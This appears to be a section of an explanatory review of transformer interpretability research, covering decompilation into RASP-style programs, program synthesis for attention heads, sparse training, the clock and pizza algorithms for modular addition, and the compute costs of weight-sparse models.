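Huang and colleagues rewrite a normally trained transformer as an enormous program that computes the same thing, then remove the parts that don't affect its behaviour. The program is written in their language D-RASP, a version of RASP with soft attention. The method doesn't need examples of weights paired with code.

The translation starts from the fact that the residual stream is a sum. At the first layer, it is the token's embedding plus the position's embedding, which we can write as E·token + P·position. With Q and K for the matrices that produce queries and keys, a head's score for two positions is

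(E·token + P·position)ᵀ QᵀK (E·token + P·position)

where the left bracket describes the position that is looking and the right bracket the position it looks at. Multiplying this out gives four terms. One of them compares token with token, using the matrix EᵀQᵀKE. This matrix has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so a single entry shows how strongly "b" looks for "a". The other three compare tokens with positions, positions with tokens, and positions with positions. Rotating the stream would change E, Q and K but leave EᵀQᵀKE the same, so the program doesn't depend on the arbitrary dimensions that make the stream so hard to read.

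Layer normalisation gets in the way of this. It computes

γ × (x − mean of x) / √(variance of x + ε) + β

where γ and β are learned and ε is a tiny constant. The divisor depends on the whole stream at once, so the result doesn't split into one piece for tokens and another for positions. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a fixed scaling can replace the division with almost no effect on the model's output. This works if the numbers in the stream always have about the same spread. If the spread is 1 for some inputs and 10 for others, it may not.

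Huang and colleagues prove that, when the assumption holds exactly, every transformer of GPT-2's type has a D-RASP program that gives the same output for every input, and that this program can be computed from the weights. In 2023, Friedman and colleagues saw no clear way to turn an arbitrary transformer into a RASP program. The theorem provides a way to do this for a large class of transformers, but the resulting program is usually far too long to read.

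The program is so long because each head gathers every existing variable from other positions, and each result becomes a new variable. With four heads per layer, the two original variables become ten. Huang and colleagues then split the feed-forward part into a separate function of each variable, which doubles the number to 20. The next layer multiplies it by ten again, and its heads need a line for every *pair* of variables they compare. Their formula gives these totals:

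| Layers (four heads each) | Variables | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 56 |
| 2 | 200 | 2,016 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 165,616 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 16,201,616 |

### Shrinking the program

To make the program readable, Huang and colleagues give each part a trainable switch, much as Gao and colleagues do when they search for circuits. Training penalises any difference from the original model's predictions and every part that stays on. Huang's team removes whole groups of lines first, so they never have to write out all 16 million lines.

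They then try to replace the remaining matrices with simple ones from a library of primitives. The identity matrix, for example, makes a position attend to positions that hold the same token, and a shifted version makes it attend to the previous position. The library also includes simple functions for the feed-forward parts, such as setting the largest entry of a list to 1 and the rest to 0. If no primitive fits, they inspect the learned matrix or function themselves.

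They count an extraction as successful if the program matches the model on at least 90% of test inputs. The program matches on an input only if it reproduces all of the model's predictions for that input, including mistakes.

For finding the most frequent character in a string, they extracted equivalent three-line programs from a one-layer and a four-layer model, starting from 56 lines and 16,201,616 lines. Another short program comes from a model trained on strings of brackets nested at most four deep. At each step, the model has to give every symbol that could come next:

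```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1     = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1    = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

In the first line, `s=[]` means that the head has no preferences, so it averages over the whole text so far. The variable `a1` then holds the share of each symbol, including the special token at the start. The second line turns these shares into a score for each possible next symbol, the third passes the scores on unchanged, and the last turns each score into a yes or no. An opening bracket is allowed if

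share of "(" − share of ")" < 4 × share of the start token

A closing bracket is allowed if there are more "(" than ")", and the string may end if there are equally many.

| Text so far | Start token | ( | ) | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | ( or end |
| (( | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | ( or ) |
| (((( | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | ) |
|() | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | ( or end |

Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit also averaged over the text, and it failed on long lists because the average shrank. In this program, the start token's share shrinks at the same rate, so the comparison still works. But the second line isn't fully decompiled. It still stands for a learned function, and the researchers worked out its rule from sample inputs and outputs.

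The extracted sorting program is also surprisingly simple, since at each step it looks for the smallest number larger than the one it has just written. Friedman and colleagues' sorting program, which came from a network designed to be readable, had about 300 lines, many of them tied to particular positions. The tasks differ, because Huang and colleagues' model writes out its answer one number at a time and its input lists contain no repeated numbers, but in this case the standard transformer had learned a cleaner method.

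### Why extraction works for some models

Huang and colleagues trained small models on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule such as "never three zeros in a row". Training inputs had up to 50 tokens, and test inputs had up to 150. A model counts as handling longer inputs if it is right on at least 90% of inputs with 101 to 150 tokens.

| | Handled longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Failed on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled |
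|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The table includes only the model that did best on long inputs for each task, out of many combinations of size and training settings, so the rates would be lower for a typical model. When the researchers retrained one architecture ten times for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks, they could decompile 56 of the 80 models. They decompiled all ten sorting models but only one of the ten that learned to count from one number to another.

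The pattern fits the length-generalisation conjecture, which *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* and later papers developed. It holds that a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones if a short RASP program can solve the task. Such a program applies the same rule at every position, so it keeps working on longer inputs, unlike rules tied to particular positions. If models handle long inputs because they have learned a short program, researchers should be able to extract it from those models but not from models that fail on long inputs.

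One model that copies strings changed in this way during training. At a late checkpoint, it was right on 99.9% of short inputs and 81% of the longest, and Huang and colleagues couldn't decompile it. By the end of training, it was right on 100% of short inputs and 99% of the longest, and they were able to decompile it. The resulting program was the induction circuit, written entirely with primitives from the library.

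The link isn't exact, however. Huang and colleagues decompiled two retrained models that had failed on longer inputs in a task of answering three interleaved questions. The three failures in the first row of the table are also weaker evidence than they look. The model for addition got only half its answers right even on short inputs, so it may not have learned the task.

Failure to decompile a model doesn't prove that it has no simple algorithm. The models for brackets nested up to two, four and twelve deep were all decompiled. The model for a depth of three was right on every test input, including the longest, but decompiling it failed because the researchers couldn't replace its layer normalisation with a fixed scaling. It probably has a simple algorithm too, since the models for both shallower and deeper nesting do.

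The failures may also arise because a program for a model that does poorly on long inputs has to reproduce the model's errors, which may follow no simple rule. Huang and colleagues tested this with six models that were almost perfect on short inputs and poor on long ones, requiring the programs to match them only on short inputs. This worked for three models. The other three still needed their original layer normalisation, even though their answers on short inputs were nearly perfect.

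Huang and colleagues didn't apply the method to language models. They think a short program is unlikely to describe an entire language model, because the training text is so varied. But they suggest that language models might contain short programs for particular tasks, since researchers have already found induction circuits in them.

### Python programs for attention heads

Another way to reach larger models is to explain one small part at a time. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) wrote programs for individual attention heads in pretrained language models, including GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. The largest of these has 672 heads and about 3 billion parameters.

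They recorded each head's attention on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and gave a summary to a language model. The language model wrote a Python function that takes a sentence and predicts how much each token attends to every other. It then saw the function's best and worst predictions and revised it once. The researchers measured the overlap between the real attention and the program's as

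overlap = Σ min(real, program) / Σ max(real, program)

Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the first token and 0.2 on the second, while the program puts everything on the first. The overlap is 0.8 / 1.2, or about 67%.

For each head, Hayes and colleagues then searched all the programs written for that model and kept the best match. That program had been written for a different head in 96% of cases for GPT-2 and 99.9% for TinyLlama. The search therefore improved the fit considerably, and the language model's explanations of individual heads were often poor.

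The paper's figures are not fully consistent. The abstract gives a median overlap of up to 70% from fewer than 1,000 programs, but the method section gives a total of 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models (GPT-2, TinyLlama, Llama and BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions). The main text gives average overlaps of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama, but a table in the appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. The suggestion that heads in larger models are easier to describe therefore needs more evidence.

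Many heads are easy to match because they mostly attend to the first token. Researchers call the first token an attention sink in such cases, because heads seem to attend to it when they have nothing useful to compute. In the example above, a program that always chose the first token reached 67%. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many of their high-scoring programs are not very complex.

### Putting the programs into the models

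A better test is to let a program control the head's attention while the model runs. Hayes and colleagues replaced heads in this way, starting with those the programs matched best, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16%. When they used programs of the wrong type, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% after only 5–10% of heads were replaced, so the choice of program matters.

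The comparison with deleting heads is less favourable. In GPT-2 and Llama, programs did better than deletion at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads were gone. Hayes and colleagues think the best-matched heads are mostly attention sinks, which the model hardly needs.

This also weakens their result on six question-answering benchmarks, where they replaced 30–40% of heads without a significant loss and concluded that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. GPT-2 did about as well when they deleted the same heads, up to roughly half of them, and TinyLlama did up to about a third. If deleting a head doesn't change a benchmark score, the score can't be evidence that a program has captured what the head does. Each benchmark also had only 200 questions, so differences of a few percentage points could be chance.

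A substantial share of the heads have an overlap below 60%, and Hayes and colleagues attribute most of the damage from replacing many heads to these poor matches. In GPT-2, heads in earlier layers were generally harder to match. BERT's heads were the hardest of all to match.

Even a perfect program would explain only which tokens a head attends to. The model's own weights still determine what the head copies from those tokens and what it does with that information, and the method doesn't cover the feed-forward layers. The program also works directly from the text. It can call spaCy, a language-processing library, to find the subject of a verb, whereas the head has to get that information from the residual stream. The program may therefore pick the right word without explaining how the earlier layers identified it.

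### Fine-tuning a trained model into a simpler one

Researchers can also change the pretrained model itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) continues training a language model with a penalty on attention connections. The training can remove connections only if the model's loss stays at its original level. The finished model has far fewer connections to trace, and nobody had to train it from scratch.

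According to Barez and colleagues, each head in the fine-tuned model attends only to specific tokens, and the model performs nearly as well as the original. They suggest that many attention patterns in standard models may be redundant noise. If so, the sparse model would show the original's patterns with the noise removed. But *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* describes the model as reorganising its connections during fine-tuning, so some of its attention patterns may be new. Both possibilities are consistent with an unchanged loss. The paper also leaves open whether a model trained with the penalty from the start would develop different or simpler circuits. Sparse attention makes it easier to see where information moves, but it doesn't make the feed-forward neurons any easier to read.

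Fine-tuning could also help with decompilation. Huang and colleagues cite experiments by Baroni and colleagues, who fine-tuned trained language models, up to the largest version of GPT-2, to work without ordinary layer normalisation, with little loss of performance. Such a model comes close to satisfying the assumption behind the exact translation, but the size of the resulting program is still an obstacle. For the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, Huang and colleagues' formula gives more than 10²⁶ lines before pruning. They prune in stages, so they wouldn't need to write out the whole program, but the largest models they decompiled had four layers.

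## Why a readable network for a task does not explain a standard transformer

When a standard transformer is too large to decompile, researchers who start from a readable network still have to argue that the transformer works the same way. Matching answers don't establish this, because the two networks may use different methods. Training a readable network on the same text as a language model would make the two easier to compare, but size, expressiveness and cost make this difficult.

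### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition is the best-studied case of networks using two methods for one task. It works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12 (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023). Many of the networks learned to arrange the numbers in a circle, but not all of them used the circle in the same way.

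The clock method adds angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Together they make 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the angle of 1.

The pizza method uses the midpoint between the two numbers. For 0 and 1, the midpoint is in the direction of 15°, and for 6 and 7 it is on the opposite side of the centre, at 195°. All pairs that add up to 1 have their midpoints on the line through these two points, and every other answer has its own line. The network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on to get the answer.

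Both methods give every possible answer c a score. If w is the angle between one number and the next, the scores for the inputs a and b are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For the right answer, cos(w(a + b − c)) is 1. The clock method therefore always gives it the full score, while the pizza score depends on how far apart the inputs are:

| Inputs | Right answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
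|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line. The networks made up for this weakness by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair far apart on one circle was closer on another. Zhong and colleagues found that a pizza network restricted to one of its circles got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% when it had three.

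The design of the network affected which method it learned. The researchers blended each head's learned attention with a fixed pattern that treats all positions alike, and varied the proportions. Networks with mostly learned attention tended to use the clock method, which requires multiplying numbers, as attention can. Networks with mostly fixed attention tended to use the pizza method, which needs only absolute values. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to learn the clock method.

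All the networks in this comparison were perfectly accurate on validation data. Many other accurate networks used neither method. Only 34% of the accurate one-layer networks arranged their numbers in circles, and at most 12% of those with two to four layers did. Zhong and colleagues did not explain most of the rest.

Making a network readable changes it much more than adjusting the share of learned attention does. A Transformer Program replaces soft attention with hard attention, feed-forward layers with lookup tables, and a shared residual stream with separate variables, so there is little reason to assume that it would learn the same method as a standard transformer. Even within one readable design, the Discrete Transformer, hiding two of the network's earlier answers made it learn a different formula.

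### When two methods count as one

Researchers now dispute whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it down to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. In the networks, the neurons that work with one circle narrow the answer down to numbers close together on that circle, and a handful of circles can single out one answer.

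Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argued that the clock method doesn't occur naturally in trained networks. They downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' clock networks and plotted the activity of its first-layer neurons for every pair of inputs. The points formed a flat disc, as they would if the network simply added two points on a circle. A pizza network's points formed nearly the same disc. They also trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which inputs activated each neuron most strongly. The results for the two designs were almost indistinguishable. A simpler network that received the two numbers side by side, without adding them first, produced a doughnut shape in four dimensions instead.

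These findings may be compatible with the earlier ones, since Zhong and colleagues mainly studied how the outputs depend on the inputs, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues focused on the first layer. The dispute is also partly about how much detail belongs to an algorithm. Any two networks that add correctly do the same thing if the description is coarse enough. Anyone who uses a readable network to explain a standard one therefore has to specify the level of detail at which the two should match. For example, it may be true that both networks combine several circles, even if a claim about what a particular neuron computes doesn't hold for both.

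Even two standard transformer language models can complete the same sentences in different ways. Sun and Toneva compared models on sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary, which the model has to finish with the right name. Their score for shared algorithms, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two. Earlier studies had also found one circuit for this task in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models.

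The high scores within each family are more encouraging. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters seemed to use the same algorithm as one with 2.8 billion, so researchers might only need to interpret the smaller one. Gao and colleagues hope for a similar match between sparse and dense models, which they think may share circuit motifs, small patterns like the induction circuit that recur in many networks. Researchers would then learn from readable models what to look for in large ones.

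Their evidence for this is still indirect. Sparse and dense models mostly have trouble predicting the same tokens, and the correlation is about as strong as between two dense models with different random starting points. But some tokens are hard to predict by any method, so this is weak evidence about how the models work. Sun and Toneva's test is more direct, but for these language models it relied on circuits that other researchers had already identified. A shared motif would give researchers a good first guess about a large model, but they would still have to check it in that model.

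### Agreement on familiar inputs

Even a simplified copy of a network can mislead readers about the original. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) compared trained transformers with simplified versions of them. Two of the researchers had also designed Transformer Programs.

One study trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the attention head in the second layer has to find the last bracket that is still open. The researchers compressed this head's queries and keys to four dimensions, keeping the directions along which they varied most in a sample of training strings. Interpretability researchers often simplify heads this way before trying to explain them.

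On new strings that followed a familiar pattern of opening and closing brackets, the compressed network made almost the same predictions as the original. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the compressed network often predicted something different. The compressed network seemed to have kept only rough information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. In "([{", the brackets are at depths 1, 2 and 3, so a head with only odd-or-even information can distinguish the second bracket from the other two but may confuse the first with the third.

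Four-layer models trained on Java code showed a similar gap. When the researchers compressed one head at a time, the simplified models matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the code. Compressing a head that seemed to belong to an induction circuit reduced agreement on these words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. But agreement was no worse on Java code that was more deeply nested than any the models had seen.

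A readable network trained separately is a much less faithful substitute for a transformer than a compressed copy is, so agreement on a test set is even weaker evidence that the two will behave alike on other inputs. Researchers can partly address this by comparing them on deliberately unusual inputs, as Gao and colleagues did when they used their bracket circuit to predict mistakes on long lists. That check was especially important because pruning can find circuits that the complete model doesn't use.

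### A language model has no single task

Sorting has correct answers and textbook algorithms, so researchers can check both what a network outputs and how it works. Recognising names has no textbook algorithm, but people can still label the names in a text. A language model learns only to predict the next token, and what that requires depends on the text. "The capital of France is" requires a fact, "17 + 25 =" requires arithmetic, and "The keys to the cabinet" requires grammar. A readable network for one of these tasks would cover a tiny part of what the language model does, and the model may handle that part with components it also uses for other tasks.

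Sun and Toneva tried to break next-token prediction into simpler tasks. They compared how GPT-2 predicts various kinds of token with how it identifies a word's part of speech. The similarity score for all tokens together was 0.48, and the scores for articles and prepositions didn't differ significantly from that. The scores were clearly higher for closing brackets and quotation marks, and for punctuation that ends a sentence. This suggests that GPT-2 predicts some tokens in much the same way as it identifies parts of speech, but researchers would still need to explain how it identifies parts of speech.

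Gao and colleagues propose bridging a large model only on a narrow kind of text, such as text involving deception. This would leave most of the model unexplained, but the approach makes sense if the question is equally narrow, because someone who wants to know why a model refuses certain requests doesn't need to know how it adds numbers.

However, identifying texts that involve deception is much harder than identifying strings that need closing. The bracket experiments also suggest that a sparse model fitted to known examples of deception could match the large model on all of them but differ from it on a new kind, which is the case researchers would most want to understand.

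### How wide a readable GPT-2 would be

Suppose someone tried to build a general language model as a Transformer Program anyway. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. If every variable can hold any token, the formula for the width of a Transformer Program's residual stream gives

(2 + 12 × 12) × 50,257 = 7,337,522 dimensions

GPT-2's own stream has 768. The formula doesn't even include feed-forward blocks, which would add more variables.

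Each head's matching rule would also need a row and a column for every token, which makes 50,257², or about 2.5 billion, entries per head. That is roughly 20 times the number of weights in GPT-2, and training would have to adjust a probability for every entry. After training, each row would contain only a single 1, so a computer could store the rule as a list of 50,257 matches, but few people would call that list readable.

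Friedman and colleagues avoided this problem in their named-entity program by describing each word with four variables of 32 values each. Since 32⁴ is about a million, four such variables could give every GPT-2 token its own code. Two more could number all 1,024 positions that GPT-2 can read, because 32² = 1,024. The width would then be

(4 + 2 + 12 × 12) × 32 = 4,800 dimensions

and a matching rule would need only 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries. The stream would be about six times as wide as GPT-2's, which is quite manageable.

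But a head could no longer read a whole token. It reads one variable at a time, and each value of that variable would stand for a group of about 1,570 tokens on average. In the task with letters and numbers, a head could look for an earlier "a", but here it could look only for an earlier token from the same group. Copying a whole token would take four heads, one for each variable, and all four would have to choose the same position. It was already hard to train heads to choose among a handful of variables, and those in the last layer would have 138 to choose from.

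The groups may not mean much either. In the named-entity program, one value of a variable covers "Australia", "France", "Spain" and "England", which are all countries, but another covers "second", "told", "b", "did" and "spokesman". That program had a vocabulary of only 10,000 words. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the groups would be about five times as large, and many of their members would be fragments of words. Friedman and colleagues suggest training with a preference for more interpretable programs, which might produce clearer groups, but it would be difficult to sort an entire vocabulary into 32 groups that all make sense.

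### What hard attention leaves out

Transformer Programs also rely mainly on hard attention, which limits what they can compute. One example is computing parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even) with a one-layer network that has three hard-attention heads and gives its answer at the last position.

Each head ranks the possible bits at every position and reads the highest-ranked one that the string contains. If one head's top choice is a 1 at position 4, it reads that bit in every string that has a 1 there. We can set position 4 to 1, then find the second head's top choice among the bits that are still possible and set that too, and do the same for the third head. Fixing these three positions and the last one fixes the output. In a string of ten bits, the other six are still free. Flipping any one of them changes the right answer but not the network's, so the network must get some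 strings wrong whatever its weights are.

Soft attention doesn't have this limitation. If a string of ten bits contains four 1s, a head that attends equally to all ten bits outputs 0.4. Flipping any bit changes the output to 0.3 or 0.5, and the feed-forward layer can use the difference to find the right answer. But the difference shrinks as the string gets longer. With 1,000 bits, one flip changes the output by only 0.001.

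Extra layers help hard attention because later heads can use what earlier heads have collected. The program that computes parity from left to right relies on this, but it needs almost as many layers as there are bits. Friedman and colleagues cite Hahn (2020) and Hao and colleagues (2022) for the general conclusion that hard-attention transformers are less expressive than standard ones. If a standard transformer solves a task by averaging, as Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit does, a program with only hard attention has to solve it differently.

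The numerical heads in Transformer Programs recover some of the lost ability by counting every match. Hard attention may also be close to what some standard heads do. Earlier work had found that transformers trained on nested brackets put almost all their final-layer attention on the last open bracket. *Interpretability Illusions* therefore replaced the soft attention in its network's second-layer head with hard attention. The network behaved almost exactly as before, except on brackets nested more deeply than in training.

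There, the hard-attention version was slightly more accurate than the original. The original often attended most to the right bracket but also attended too much to others, which led to mistakes. Someone who used the hard-attention version to explain the original would have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting.

### Why sparse weights cost so much

Weight-sparse transformers keep soft attention and need neither labels nor a variable for every token. Their main drawback is that training and running them each take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as for a dense model of similar ability.

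AI chips are fast because they process solid blocks of numbers, copying each block into nearby memory and multiplying it with special circuits called tensor cores. A model in which 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero should need very little arithmetic, but a block of 128 × 256 of its weights would contain about 33 nonzero weights, and the chip would move and multiply more than 32,000 zeros along with them.

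The alternative is to collect only the nonzero weights and multiply them using the chip's general-purpose circuits. On Nvidia's widely used H100 chip, these circuits perform about 60 trillion operations per second, compared with about 989 trillion for the tensor cores. If only the arithmetic took time, skipping the zeros would be faster whenever fewer than about 6% of the weights were nonzero. Gao and colleagues report an advantage when fewer than 1% are nonzero. The threshold is presumably lower because collecting scattered weights also takes time.

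A chip designed for sparse models wouldn't completely solve the problem. It would need wiring that could send any weight to any arithmetic circuit, and that wiring would take up space that a chip for dense models can use for more arithmetic. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models can't become as efficient as dense ones.

The researchers do think large savings are possible. Some tensor cores can skip zeros if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, which at best doubles the cores' speed. In their tests, the gain was usually smaller and appeared mainly in models with 1% to 50% of their weights left.

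The software can also find the largest values faster. The standard method sorts all the values, but it is much faster to guess a threshold, count how many values exceed it, and adjust the guess until the right number do. An approximate answer may be good enough for most of the training, as long as the last few steps are exact.

Other parts of training are harder to speed up. Any weight that is zero may later become large enough to keep, so the software calculates an update and stores running averages of past updates for every weight at every step. Gao and colleagues suggest estimating which weights to keep, or spreading the calculation over many steps. When they tried to store only the most important averages, training got noticeably worse. They would also like to combine sparse weights with a mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only part of the network.

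Gao and colleagues consider these engineering problems solvable. Even with a tenfold reduction in computation, a sparse model would still need 10 to 100 times as much as its dense equivalent. That might be acceptable for a research model with only a few users, but the model's value would depend on how closely its circuits resembled those of the models researchers wanted to understand.

### Using the readable network itself

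For a narrow task, there may be no need to explain a standard transformer. Someone who wants to find the names in news articles could use Friedman and colleagues' program, which did better than the standard transformer they trained on the same sentences. Its size isn't a problem. Its stream holds 23 variables of 32 dimensions each: four for the word, one for the position, 16 for the attention heads and two for the feed-forward blocks. That makes 736 dimensions, slightly fewer than GPT-2's stream has.

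Questions about transfer don't arise when the readable network is the one deployed, because the code computes what that network computes. If the program labels a city as a company, a developer can use a debugger to find the variables that caused the mistake. For a very small task, the developer may even be able to test every input, as Lee and colleagues did with their repaired counting programs. Rudin's case for readable models in serious decisions applies most directly here, since the people affected could examine the model that made the decision.

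A pretrained language model would probably find many more names than the program, and the program's decisions may be hard to understand even when a developer can trace them. A developer can test both points by counting the names each system misses and asking a colleague to explain some of the program's mistakes from its code.
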